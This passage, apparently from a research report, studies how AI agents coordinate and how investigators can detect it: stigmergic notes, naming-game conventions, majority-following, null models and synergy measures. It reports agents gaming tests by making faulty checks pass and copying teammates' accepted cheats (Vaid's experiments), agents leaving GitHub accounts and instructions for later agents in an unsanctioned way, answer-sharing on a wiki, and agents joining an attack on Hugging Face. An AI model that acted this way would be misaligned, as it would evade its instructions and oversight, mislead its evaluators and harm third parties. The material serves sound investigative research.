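Most names were active for only about two hours, but pages typically stayed up for about fifteen days before the moderator deleted them. Through these pages, agents could pass habits on to others that started long after they had stopped. Stopping every running agent would then not end the coordination if the next batch could still read the pages.

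The UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a cybersecurity challenge by seven models, mostly Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In late July 2026, one agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge. It also left accounts and files with instructions for reusing them. Later agents found and used these. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access but describes their conduct as unsanctioned.

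AISI found that in some runs a faulty prompt had led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. That would fit the OpenAI case, where most of the agents on the board had tasks that no model had solved. But in other AISI runs, agents took unsanctioned actions even though they had the instructions they needed. Repairing the task would probably have reduced such behaviour but not eliminated it.

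Agents also write for their successors when they have an approved way to talk. The AI Village is a long-running project in which 27 agents, each running a different model, share a group chat and work on goals set by the organisers. Several agents have independently written onboarding guides for future arrivals. One, running Claude Opus 4.6, built a "memory palace" of 44,363 rooms to record events and conversations, although many of its entries are distorted or missing. Some of the goals call for cooperation, and agents have often helped one another even when they were supposed to compete. The AI Village is therefore weak evidence about whether agents would set up a hidden channel, but it suggests that they leave notes even for agents running different models.

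In stigmergy, agents coordinate through traces left in a shared environment, such as notes. The sign of it is a change in an agent's behaviour after it opens a trace, whether or not the agent that left the trace is still running. Investigators can look for details in the agent's later behaviour that it could hardly have got elsewhere, such as a login, a file location or a mistake in the note. If the agent found the same solution before opening the note, that is evidence of parallel behaviour instead.

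### Conventions that grow from pairs

A convention can also form among agents that never see the group as a whole. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024) tested this with a naming game in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*. Their program repeatedly paired two of 24 agents at random, and each agent picked one of ten letters without seeing the other's choice. Both agents gained 100 points if the letters matched and lost 50 if they didn't. Each agent could see its own last five turns and had instructions to maximise its own points.

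The researchers therefore rewarded agents for agreeing with their current partner, but not for agreeing across the group. The prompt did not mention a group. Populations of each of the four models still settled on a single letter, and three of the models did so within about 15 rounds. Populations of up to 200 agents also reached agreement.

The process is easiest to follow with only two letters, Q and M. In tests of Llama 3.1, an agent that had matched its first partner repeated its letter 99.4% of the time, while one that had not switched letters 97.3% of the time. If M is slightly more common, agents that play M match more often and keep playing it. Agents that play Q fail more often and switch, which makes M even more common.

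Both chance and bias in the agents' responses affect which letter wins. On their first turn, the Llama 3.1 agents chose M 50.8% of the time, showing no detectable preference. By the third turn the figure was 56.3%, because the agents reacted differently to histories that were mirror images of each other. An agent that had played M while its partner played Q, and then Q while its partner played M, chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped throughout, it chose Q only 45.1% of the time. A preference can therefore emerge over a series of exchanges even though an agent tested alone shows none.

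When the letter A was available, populations consistently settled on it because individual agents already preferred it. Two separate groups could adopt the same convention this way without ever having been in contact, so an investigator can't infer contact from a shared convention alone.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how easily a few agents could overturn an established convention. They let a population agree on one letter, then added a committed minority of agents that always play the other letter. The minority needed to convert everyone ranged from 2% to 67% of the population, depending on the model and on which letter was already in use. A similar experiment with people found a threshold of about 25%. The lowest figure came from Llama 3 in a population of 48, where 2% is about one agent. But those agents could remember only three turns instead of five, which may have made them easier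 to sway, so these results are not a fair comparison of the models.

Llama 3.1 populations that started in full agreement on the weaker letter switched to the stronger one on their own. A sudden change of convention in a real network therefore does not prove that someone planted agents to cause it.

If coordination arose through pairwise matching, the logs should show a period in which several forms compete. Agents keep a form after exchanges that work and drop it after exchanges that fail, until one form quickly takes over. The personal mailboxes on OpenAI's message board spread differently, because agents adopted them after seeing a working example rather than after a series of failed exchanges.

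### Following a visible majority

An agent that can see what everyone else has chosen does not need a history of successes and failures. *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026) tested agents in this position. Half of the agents started with one of two meaningless options, such as "k" and "z", and half with the other. The program then picked agents one at a time, showed each what all the others supported, and asked which it wanted to support.

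The agents had no memory of earlier steps. The researchers neither told them to agree nor rewarded them for it. The main prompt referred to the other agents as "your friends", which could have encouraged agreement, but the more advanced models behaved almost identically when the prompt used "people" instead.

To describe the result, let m be the number of agents with the first option minus the number with the second, divided by the total. It is 0 if the group is evenly split and 1 or −1 if everyone agrees. For nearly all the models, the probability that an agent chose the first option was close to

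P(m) = ½ [1 + tanh(βm)]

The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the majority force, measures how strongly an agent leans towards the more popular option. When β is 0, the agent chooses either option with equal probability, and when β is very large, it almost always joins the majority.

The formula for one agent also predicts what a large group will do. Count a choice of the first option as +1 and a choice of the second as −1. The average new choice is then 2P(m) − 1, which equals tanh(βm). The group settles when new choices no longer shift the majority, which happens when

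m = tanh(βm)

An even split always satisfies this equation, but it may not last. Chance may produce a small majority, such as m = 0.10. If β is 0.8, the next choices average tanh(0.08), or about 0.08, so the majority shrinks towards zero. If β is 1.2, they average tanh(0.12), or about 0.12, so the majority grows. It stops growing at m ≈ 0.66, when about 83% of the agents hold the same option, because tanh(1.2 × 0.66) is again about 0.66. A majority therefore lasts only if β is above 1, and it falls short of full agreement when β is just above 1.

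A small group can go from a large majority to full agreement by chance. De Marzo and colleagues estimate that this happens quickly if β exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. That threshold is roughly 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

In 20 simulations with 50 agents each, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo always reached full agreement, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku never did. For most models, β fell as groups grew, so each had a size beyond which agreement became very unlikely. This limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet, β was still well above the threshold at 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. More capable models generally had higher limits, and all of these models date from 2024 or earlier, so current ones can probably agree in larger groups.

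De Marzo told the journalist Esra Öz that every model the researchers tested obeys the same mathematical law (*1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, 2026). In the 2024 paper, however, GPT-3.5 Turbo was an exception, going against small majorities to some extent. The law depends on the options being meaningless. When the researchers used "yes" and "no", the agents favoured "yes" so strongly that the formula no longer fitted. De Marzo said that "a basic ingredient is in place" but did not claim that agents can already work together on complex tasks.

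El, Paeng and colleagues (2026), in *Physics of Agents*, studied over 10,000 communities whose agents could give reasons. In most of them, 32 agents spent eight rounds discussing either a political statement or a mathematics problem with two possible answers. Each agent had its own expertise or personality, and sent messages that stated its position and one reason for it. The paper describes no reward for agreement, but the setup sorted the messages into those from "friendly" and "unfriendly" connections, and this sorting could influence whom an agent believed.

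Their basic model extends the majority formula. The probability that agent i takes the first side is

P = σ(β Σ J_ij s_j + g_i)

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1 and s_j is the current side of agent j, either +1 or −1. J_ij is +1 for a friendly connection, −1 for an unfriendly one and 0 if the two agents are not connected. The last term, g_i, represents agent i's own leaning on the question. If every connection is friendly and no agent has a leaning, this reduces to the majority formula with β on a different scale.

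El and colleagues then gave friendly and unfriendly connections separate weights. On new questions, this version predicted an agent's next position with 75–86% accuracy, on a measure where assuming that nobody ever changes sides scores 50%. Friendly connections pulled agents together more strongly than unfriendly ones pushed them apart, which favours consensus.

Most communities began with weak opinions, which became stronger as the agents exchanged messages, and consensus became more common. This change over time is the main finding. The overall shares of indifferent, polarised and agreeing communities mean little, because El and colleagues set the boundaries so that each group would contain about a third of the observations.

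In communities of GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3.5-9B, the original majority weakened or lost in up to 11–12% of cases. In the mathematics problems, majorities with the wrong answer switched to the right one more often than the reverse, and the fitted model gives more influence to agents that hold the right answer. On political statements, groups moved from left to right more often than from right to left. The agents responded to more than how many others held a view, so an investigator who sees a group converge should check whether someone had posted a good argument.

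Plotting each agent's choice against what it could see can help distinguish majority-following from the copying on DseWiki. If 80% of the visible examples use one form, an agent that copies in proportion will use it about 80% of the time, while an agent that follows the majority with a β of 2 will use it about 92% of the time. The plot is a straight line for proportional copying and an S-shaped curve for majority-following. Of the two, only majority-following makes a small lead grow by itself. The difference between the plots is small near an even split, so this test needs many observations.

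### Copying conduct that seems to be allowed

In the studies so far, the agents could agree without breaking any rule. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) examined whether agents would copy something that their instructions forbade. Vaid fixed the plan for each of the 17 experiments in advance. The experiments covered 20,111 agent sessions, most of them with GPT-5.6 Luna.

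Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests expected the wrong answer, so correct code would fail. Its instructions were not to tamper with the tests or write code that recognised their inputs, and to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed or report the problem, while a cheating agent made the faulty test pass. Nobody told the agents to agree or rewarded them for it, but many could open a record of their teammates' code, with labels showing which submissions the system had accepted.

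When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, 33% cheated in the first round, before the record contained anything to copy. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team instructions, which said that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Of 68 agents that worked alone with this sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents that had an empty record and did not see the sentence. A shared instruction can therefore lead many agents to cheat without any of them copying another, so an investigator should read the prompts before looking for an agent that started it.

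Of the agents that could see a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. This gap probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat, because 33% of team agents had cheated even with an empty record, and teams with only honest work in the record may have had problems that were less tempting to cheat on. Vaid's experiments with planted cheats avoid this difficulty. One accepted cheat raised the rate from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra, and from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

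A visible cheat might influence an agent by making cheating seem permitted, or by providing working code where every honest attempt fails. Vaid tested the first explanation by showing agents the same cheat with different labels. When a line in the record showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%. Permission therefore matters, but most agents still copied the cheat.

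The second explanation also has support. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that saw them went on to cheat. Cheating also rose from 0% to 14% when agents saw six honest teammates fail. Those agents had no method to copy and no sign of approval, so repeated failure may itself push an agent towards cheating.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the latest code from six neighbours without labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. Among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, when honest agents gave no warnings, the share of agents that cheated rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. But on a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. Cheating can evidently spread through a network, but whether it does depends heavily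 on the task.

Agents that continued in the same conversation after seeing an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on their next problem, at 70% compared with 32%. The effect was much weaker when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, at 39% compared with 32%. An investigator can therefore expect an agent that witnessed the original conduct to behave differently from one that received only a summary of it.

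Warnings from honest agents worked best before the system had approved a cheat. When the cheat had no label, 20% of the agents that received a warning in the team chat cheated. When the record showed the cheat as accepted, 82% cheated despite the same warning. A warning in the record itself, rather than in the chat, had almost no effect. When reconstructing a case, it helps to check whether anyone objected, where the objection appeared, and whether the conduct had already succeeded by then.

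Something similar seems to have happened in the attack on Hugging Face. Anderson cites an agent that reasoned it should continue because of "peers doing it". But Anderson points out that agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Their peers' conduct may have given them an excuse to do what they were already inclined to do.

If agents are copying a behavior, it should become more common after they see it succeed and less common when the sign of approval disappears. An agent may mention the approval in its written reasoning, as agents often did in Vaid's experiments, but it can also leave out the real cause. A search for identical code may miss the influence too, because every agent that cheated in Vaid's first experiment wrote its own version.

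### Separating the routes in a real case

Several explanations often fit the same event. For example, agents rushed to join the attack on Hugging Face once others had shown that it worked. They may have joined because they now had a working method, because so many others had joined, or because the success made the attack seem acceptable.

The order in which agents read things can help show why they joined. If many joined right after opening the working method, when few others had joined, the size of the majority can't be the main reason. If they read the method but waited until most of the board was involved, the majority is a better explanation. But the number of participants, the quality of the method and the evidence of success all increased over the same few hours, so a timeline may not separate their effects.

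An investigator can test what led an agent to join by giving fresh copies of the model the same messages the agent had read just before it joined, and changing one thing at a time. One version leaves out the method, another hides how many agents are taking part, and a third adds a note that the graders rejected the result. Each version needs many runs, because El and colleagues found that communities with identical agents, connections and questions often ended up in different states. The copies must run in an isolated test environment with no access to real targets. The outside investigators of the OpenAI case could not run such a test because they had no access to the persistent model.

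Agents may also start misbehaving at the same time without influencing one another. Anderson notes that they often share an environment, such as a code repository or a popular website, and that something in it could trigger the misbehaviour in many of them at once. This might look like contagion, but contagion reaches only agents that have had contact with an affected one. Agents responding to a common trigger change soon after they encounter the same file or page, even if none of them has seen what the others did.

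## Measuring whether agents are coordinated at all

Researchers can tell little about coordination from a count of matching actions until they compare it with a null model, which estimates how many actions would match if the agents did not influence one another.

The investigator first chooses an outcome to measure and a time step. For the twenty agents that all fetched a settings file, the outcome could be which file an agent requests next, and the time step could be the few minutes that usually pass between two requests. If the step is too short, the agents have no time to react to one another, and if it is too long, they may react several times within it, which makes the effect of any one action harder to isolate. The investigator should fix both choices before looking at the results, because anyone who tries enough outcomes and time steps will eventually find a pattern by chance.

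The best null model is usually a new run of the same agents with the shared channel switched off. If that is impossible, separate runs of the underlying AI model on similar tasks can show how similarly its copies behave, and shuffling the existing record can show how much of a pattern depends on which agent acted when. Only dependence between agents beyond these baselines is evidence of coordination.

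### Why copies look coordinated without contact

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured how often forecasting agents made the same mistakes when they worked in separate runs. The correlation between errors was 0.679 for copies of the same model and 0.396 for agents running different models, where 0 means unrelated errors and 1 means identical ones.

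A standard formula converts this correlation, ρ, into the number of independent forecasters that N agents are worth:

N_eff = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies, this is 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.679), or about 1.4. An investigator who treats ten matching actions as ten separate coincidences will therefore greatly overestimate how suspicious they are. Mixing models from different companies helps only partly. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than they would by chance.

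What counts as chance is itself open to dispute. In the simplest null model, two models with accuracies p₁ and p₂ agree on a yes-or-no question with probability

p₁p₂ + (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)

If two models are each right 75% of the time, they should agree on 62.5% of questions. But suppose both always get the easier half of the questions right, and each gets half of the rest right. Both are still 75% accurate, but they now agree on 75% of questions without any influence. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) found that estimates of excess agreement can almost disappear when the analyst changes the null model or the set of models and questions. Similarly, an error message that names a file can lead agents to the same action without any influence between them, so the baseline should use the same tasks and environment as the real case.

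Repeated runs can help to show whether agents make similar choices because they are alike or because they influence one another. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had agents choose and recommend songs from a list of 48, based on titles and lyrics. For each of 13 models, they ran one "world" of 1,440 agents that could not see one another's choices. They also ran 16 worlds of 720 agents each, where agents could see how many recommendations every song had received so far. In half of these 16 worlds, the most recommended songs also appeared at the top of the list.

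When Hashemi and colleagues randomly split the isolated agents into two halves, the songs had almost the same popularity in both. When agents could see the counts, different worlds ended up with different favourites. In all 13 models, the favourites depended heavily on chance in worlds with popularity-ordered lists, where the first 30 agents' choices predicted later popularity better than the isolated agents' preferences did.

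Separate groups therefore end up similar when their agents are merely alike, but can drift apart when the agents influence one another. Similarity between groups is less reliable as evidence that influence is absent, because influence may push every group towards an option the model strongly prefers, as happened with the letter A in the naming game. *Competing Influence in LLM Populations* (2026) makes a similar point about opinions, which may shift because agents persuade one another or because the model already favours the opinion they move towards.

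### Switching the channel off

*Frontier LLM Agents Voluntarily Communicate (Similar to Human Social Learning)* (Eichhorn, Schirmer and colleagues, 2026) compared groups of agents with and without a message board. Each group had five copies of one model, and each copy had to predict the outputs of the same eight hidden mathematical functions. Each copy first tested each function on only eight inputs, so the copies could learn more by pooling their results. The prompt mentioned the board but not other agents, and it did not tell the agents to post. Each agent's score depended only on its own predictions.

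Google's Argon 4 scored 0.629 without the board and 0.943 with it. An agent that always answered zero would score about 0.5, and a perfect one would score 1. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra gained 0.113 and 0.104. The other ten models gained little or nothing, although several posted messages. Copies of Anthropic's Fable 5.1, for example, mostly solved the problem alone and then posted a summary. When Eichhorn and colleagues allowed 16 or 32 tests per function, no other agent read any of these posts, so the number of messages is a poor measure of influence.

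The two conditions differed in their prompts as well as in access to the board, because only one prompt mentioned it. Vaid's experiments showed that a single sentence in a prompt can change what agents do. Eichhorn and colleagues also ran groups that had the board but shared none of their functions, which provides a partial check. With 16 tests per function, groups of Sol agents posted about the same number of messages before anyone had read a colleague's post, whether they shared all their functions (3.6 per run) or none (3.4). After that, groups with shared functions posted 31.8 messages and the others 7.7. Sol and Astra also gained most from the board when they shared all their functions. This suggests that the content of the messages mattered, not just the prompt's mention of the board.

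Whether agents use a channel can depend on what it already contains. In another version, agents had an unannounced shared folder instead of a board. When the folder was empty, no agent tried to communicate. When it contained one note from a fictitious agent asking for data, Sol and Astra wrote messages in every run with four or eight tests per function. GPT-6 Luna never wrote any, although 149 of its 150 agents came across the note. A test for influence that recreates a channel should therefore also recreate what the agents found there.

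Another control keeps the channel open but replaces the messages with irrelevant text. In *BOUNDARY_SYNC*, Liu (2026) had GPT-4o agents repeatedly judge gender stereotypes about jobs, and measured how far each agent's answer moved from its previous position. Compared with isolated agents, the movement was about 20% smaller when agents received summaries of the other agents' answers, 2% smaller when they received no messages, and 8% larger when they received unrelated Wikipedia text. Extra text alone therefore doesn't explain the effect. But the real messages also repeated the agent's own earlier answer and included instructions on how much weight to give it, so some of the added consistency may have come from the agent relying on its own earlier answer. Liu did not run the control that would separate this from the influence of the other agents.

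### Shuffling a record that nobody can rerun

Outside investigators often have a log of the agents' actions but no access to the model. They can still run a permutation test, though it is easy to get wrong. They shuffle the log, for example by randomly reassigning the agents' names to the recorded actions, and check whether the real log shows more coordination than the shuffled ones.

Murtuza (2026), in *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents*, applied one to DseWiki, the German wiki where OpenAI's agents shared answers. Murtuza looked for pairs of edits to the same page within 24 hours and counted how many came from two different agents. The first attempt found that all 2,286,667 pairs did, with a p-value of about 0.0005. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the null model is true.)

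The result was an artefact, because the program had discarded every pair by a single agent before the test began. Any shuffle then assigned both halves of some remaining pairs to the same agent, so the real record was bound to score highest. Its p-value of 1 in 2,001 was the smallest that 2,000 shuffles can produce.

With the error fixed and a few very busy pages left out, 24,052 of 27,162 pairs (88.55%) came from different agents, a significantly smaller share than in the shuffled records. The agents tended to make several edits in a row to a page they were already working on. Including just eight of the busy pages would have raised the number of pairs to 556,513. Almost every visitor edited those pages, whether or not it was cooperating with anyone.

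Yet the agents were passing information to one another. Murtuza found wording typical of these messages, such as "relay" and references to question rounds, in 4,320 edits, or 31.6% of the total. The permutation test missed this because how close together edits occur is a poor proxy for shared answers. A better outcome to measure would be whether an agent became more likely to give a particular answer after that answer appeared on a page it could read.

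Murtuza's first search for messages had failed too. It found only 33 because it looked for general words, such as "communicate" and "reply", that these agents seldom used. An investigator should read a sample of the record before deciding what to count.

### People behind the agents

A group can pass all of these tests because a person is coordinating it, in which case the dependence between the accounts is real but not emergent. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, shows how hard this can be to detect.

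*Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) examined over 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active accounts there, and found many of the statistical regularities of human online communities. These regularities do not by themselves show that agents organise themselves as people do, because some of the activity came from people. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, cites security researchers who found that about 17,000 human accounts were behind a claimed 1.5 million agents, and journalists who found that a security flaw let people post as any agent.

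Li tried to separate the two by how regularly accounts posted. The software that most of the agents used activated them at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, whereas a person can prompt an agent at any time. For each account, Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between posts by their average. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0, while one with gaps of one, one and ten hours has the same average gap but scores above 1.

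Of the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li classified as autonomous. Another 54.8% scored above 1, which Li took as a sign of human influence, and the rest were ambiguous.

These percentages are rough, because an agent may also post irregularly by choice or because its computer is unreliable. Li checked the posts for promotional language and other signs of human involvement, but these were not significantly associated with posting rhythm. The main evidence that irregular posting reflects human involvement comes from a 44-hour shutdown, after which owners had to reconnect their agents by hand. In the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% of the accounts that posted had irregular rhythms, far above the overall share. But a quick reconnection shows only that the owner was paying attention, and the agent may still have written the posts. Li also reports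 that an unusually large share of accounts had regular rhythms over the first few days, and attributes this to autonomous agents not needing reconnection, which contradicts the claim that owners had to reconnect them by hand. The 54.8% are more safely treated as accounts whose independence is in doubt than as accounts that people controlled.

Li's evidence about particular episodes is more useful. None of the six themes that had made Moltbook famous, including claims of consciousness, a mock religion and manifestos against humanity, began with a clearly autonomous account. The phrase "my human" spread widely, but it came from the platform's instructions to agents. Hostile posts about humanity fell from 0.43% of posts before the shutdown to 0.06% afterwards, which suggests that they depended on a few people.

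Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments in Li's initial data, nearly all of them on one day. When two or more of these accounts commented on the same post, the typical gap between their comments was 12 seconds. A script probably produced this timing, but a permutation test would classify it as extraordinary coordination. Li attributes all four accounts to one operator, but admits that their comments were more varied than usual, which is evidence against a single operator.

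An investigator could use ownership records to treat all of an owner's agents as one unit and test for coordination between owners. *MoltGraph* (2026) found that one account on the social network X, belonging to Moltbook's creator, was linked to 2,328 agents, while the next largest was linked to four. The grouping works only if the records are complete. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) acknowledges that it did not check whether every Moltbook account in its data was non-human, and other studies of the platform need the same caution.

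Agents' influence on one another is hard to isolate on an open platform, even when no people are involved. In *Measuring Collective Semantic Change in Populations of Language Model Agents*, Kopteva (2026) repeatedly sampled Moltbook posts over two months. Consecutive samples used more similar words than randomly paired samples. This shows that topics persisted for a while, but agents reacting separately to the same news would produce the same result. Several other promising patterns disappeared when Kopteva applied controls.

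### Information that only the group carries

The tests so far can show that agents depend on one another. Information theory can also show whether they all carry the same information or contribute different parts of it. The basic quantity is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

Here H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y, measured in bits, and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. If Y is the result of a fair coin toss, H(Y) is 1 bit. The mutual information is then 1 bit if X reveals the result and 0 if X is unrelated to it.

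Suppose that two agents must fetch the two halves of a file. Each tosses a fair coin to decide which half to take, and the job succeeds only if they choose different halves. Call the choices A and B, and write Y = 1 for success:

| A | B | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 |

This rule is called exclusive or, or XOR. Someone who knows only that A is 0 can't tell whether the job will succeed, because Y is 0 in one of the two remaining rows and 1 in the other. A alone therefore provides 0 bits about Y, and so does B. Together they determine Y, so they provide 1 bit of joint information, called synergy. If both agents instead had the same correct report of the outcome, each would provide 1 bit and the two together would still provide only 1, because the information they share, called redundancy, counts only once.

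Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, divide the total for two agents into four parts:

I(A, B; Y) = redundancy + unique to A + unique to B + synergy

Mutual information provides only three equations for these four unknowns, so an analyst needs a rule to define one of them. A common rule sets the redundancy equal to the smaller of I(A; Y) and I(B; Y). In the XOR example this is 0, which leaves 1 bit of synergy. Other proposed rules exist, some based on incompatible principles, so researchers who report synergy should name the rule they used.

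Riedl and Rosas argue that a group's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergy about outcomes relevant to the task. But the two agents in the example tossed their coins independently, so the synergy came entirely from the rule for success. If they had coordinated perfectly, with B always taking the half that A left, the job would always have succeeded. Their choices would then have carried no information about the outcome, because it was certain, even though B's choice could have been predicted perfectly from A's. An investigator should therefore measure how agents' actions depend on one another as well as how the outcome depends on those actions.

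Time-delayed mutual information, I(X_t; Y_{t+ℓ}), helps show how a group develops by measuring how much an agent's action at time t reveals about an outcome ℓ steps later. It can show that certain outcomes tend to follow certain actions, but a trend common to both can produce the same pattern, so the measure still needs a null model.

### Riedl's guessing game

In a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICLR, Riedl applied these ideas to the number-guessing game described earlier. Ten agents each guessed a number from 0 to 50, knowing only whether their earlier totals had been too high or too low. If the target is 55, agents that think alike can swing indefinitely between a total of 50, when they all guess 5, and a total of 60, when they all guess 6.

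Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents with each of three prompts. The plain prompt explained the game and recommended binary search (repeatedly guessing the middle of the remaining range). The second prompt also gave each agent a persona, such as a quantum computing engineer who likes classical music. The third added an instruction to consider what the others might guess and to complement them.

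For each round, Riedl recorded whether each agent had guessed above or below an equal share of the target, and whether the group's total was relatively high or low. The time step was one round, which suits a group that swings back and forth.

The first test, called the practical criterion, compares how well the group's current error V predicts its next error with how well the individual guesses X_k predict it:

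S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

If the group's error carries 1 bit of information about the next error and no single guess carries any, S is 1, which indicates synergy. But if ten identical agents make guesses that each carry that same bit, S is 1 − 10, or −9. A low score therefore does not rule out coordination, since it can mean that the agents are too much alike.

The second test, called emergence capacity, measures the synergy between two agents' current guesses in predicting both agents' next guesses, and takes the median over all 45 pairs in the group. Riedl compared the results of both tests with results from shuffled versions of the same games.

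With the practical criterion, only about 3.5% of individual groups had a p-value below 0.05, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. But when Riedl pooled the p-values of all 600 groups, the combined p-value was below 10⁻¹⁶. This can happen when many groups score slightly above their baselines and few score far above them. After correction for time trends, the typical score was above its baseline with all three prompts, though the evidence was much weaker for the third (p = 0.02) than for the plain one (p = 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁶). The method can therefore detect a small tendency across hundreds of repeated games, but would be of little use for judging a single incident.

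Emergence capacity was easier to detect, with about 32% of groups significant when tested individually. The share was 37% with the plain prompt, 44% with personas and only 18% when agents were also told to consider others. Riedl's plain-language overview describes both measures as significantly elevated with this last prompt, but that description does not fit these figures.

The choice of null model also changed which groups showed synergy. In one check, Riedl sorted the guesses into three levels instead of two and removed a simple time trend. Groups with the first two prompts then showed synergy, and those with the third did not (p = 0.991). When Riedl instead subtracted the behaviour of simulated agents that used binary search without coordinating, only groups with the third prompt showed synergy (p = 0.025). Riedl considers this the stricter test, which is reasonable because the prompts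 told the agents to use binary search. But the evidence for synergy with the third prompt then depends heavily on one version of the analysis.

The clearest effect of the third prompt was on alignment. Riedl measured how well the guesses of three agents together predicted the group's next error. With the first two prompts, the result was indistinguishable from the baseline, while with the third it was clearly higher (p = 3.5 × 10⁻¹⁴). Adding a third agent's guesses to those of the best pair provided almost no further information about the error, so the increase came mostly from information the agents shared rather than from synergy among the three. More groups also developed lasting differences between their members with the third prompt than with the other two.

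Short games make these estimates difficult because chance patterns in a small sample look like information. For two unrelated variables with a and b possible values, observed N times, a standard approximation for the false information is (a − 1)(b − 1) / (2N ln 2) bits. With 20 observations, one agent's high or low guess would seem to carry about 0.04 bits about the group's high or low error. Three agents' guesses have eight possible combinations, and together would seem to carry about 0.25 bits. Riedl reduced this bias by using only a few levels, smoothing the counts and subtracting the shuffled results. The median practical score was 0.07 after time trends were removed.

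Riedl repeated the experiment with four other models:

| Model | Success, plain prompt | Success, personas | Success, considering others | Practical criterion, pooled p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11% | 14% | 5.5% | 1.000 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 53% | 59% | 61% | 0.015 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 60% | 75% | 71% | 0.662 |
| Qwen3 | 51% | 71% | 58% | 0.0002 |

Agents running Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest model, usually got stuck alternating between totals that were too high and too low. Qwen3 agents often noticed the swings but kept rethinking what the others were doing, until Riedl added a line telling them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

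Neither test reliably tracked how often groups succeeded. Gemini had the highest success rates but failed the pooled practical test, although some of Riedl's other versions of that test detected synergy in its groups. All four models passed the pooled emergence-capacity test, including Llama 3.1 8B, whose groups nearly always lost.

Among the GPT-4.1 groups, success rates did not differ significantly between the three prompts. Groups that fail play more rounds and have longer to develop patterns, so to compare synergy with success, Riedl measured only the first ten rounds and adjusted for the 23% of games that ended sooner. Neither synergy nor redundancy predicted success alone, but the combination did (p = 0.014), with each strengthening the benefit of the other by about 27% on the scale of the statistical model. This makes sense for the game, where agents have to respond to the same feedback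 but make different guesses. The evidence that the third prompt improved success by increasing synergy was borderline (p = 0.053).

### Organisation without a shared goal

The common aim of Riedl's groups came from the prompt, which told each agent to help its group reach the target. The measurements show how the agents' guesses fitted together, and the same guesses would have given the same results whatever the agents were trying to achieve. Riedl notes that similar structure can arise in very simple systems, including models of how things spread through a population.

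A group can also share a goal and have little synergy. If a thousand copies of an agent all attack the same server in the same way, each copy's actions provide much the same information about what happens next. Riedl and Rosas point out that clones can provide only redundant information unless something makes them behave differently. Redundancy also makes a group robust, because the group can lose some members without losing the information they carried. A low synergy score therefore doesn't rule out an organised attack.

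The number of parts in a full decomposition grows so quickly with the number of variables that Riedl and Rosas consider the calculation intractable for six or more. Analysts can examine pairs or triplets instead, but they may miss patterns that only appear among more agents. The roughly 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board form about 719,000 pairs, most of which probably never exchanged a message. For a group this large, it makes more sense to pick small teams from the record, such as the agents that worked on one file, and measure whether each member's next action depended on what the others had just posted.

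## Testing whether a group of agents pursues a goal of its own

Measures of coordination cannot show what a group is working towards, so testing for a collective goal requires other standards. Philosophers have proposed several standards for deciding when people act as a group, and computer scientists have turned related ideas about goals into experiments. A group can meet one standard and fail another, so investigators should say which one they used.

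### Intending to act together

Strangers on a crowded pavement constantly adjust their steps to avoid colliding, but they aren't walking together. Bratman (2022), in *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, borrows this example from Margaret Gilbert, another philosopher, and asks what the strangers lack. According to Bratman, two people share an intention to travel to Boston if they meet five conditions:

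1. Each intends that they both make the trip.
2. Each intends this to happen partly through the other's intention, which rules out taking the other person along in the boot of a car.
3. Each intends that their detailed plans fit together and that they respond to each other along the way.
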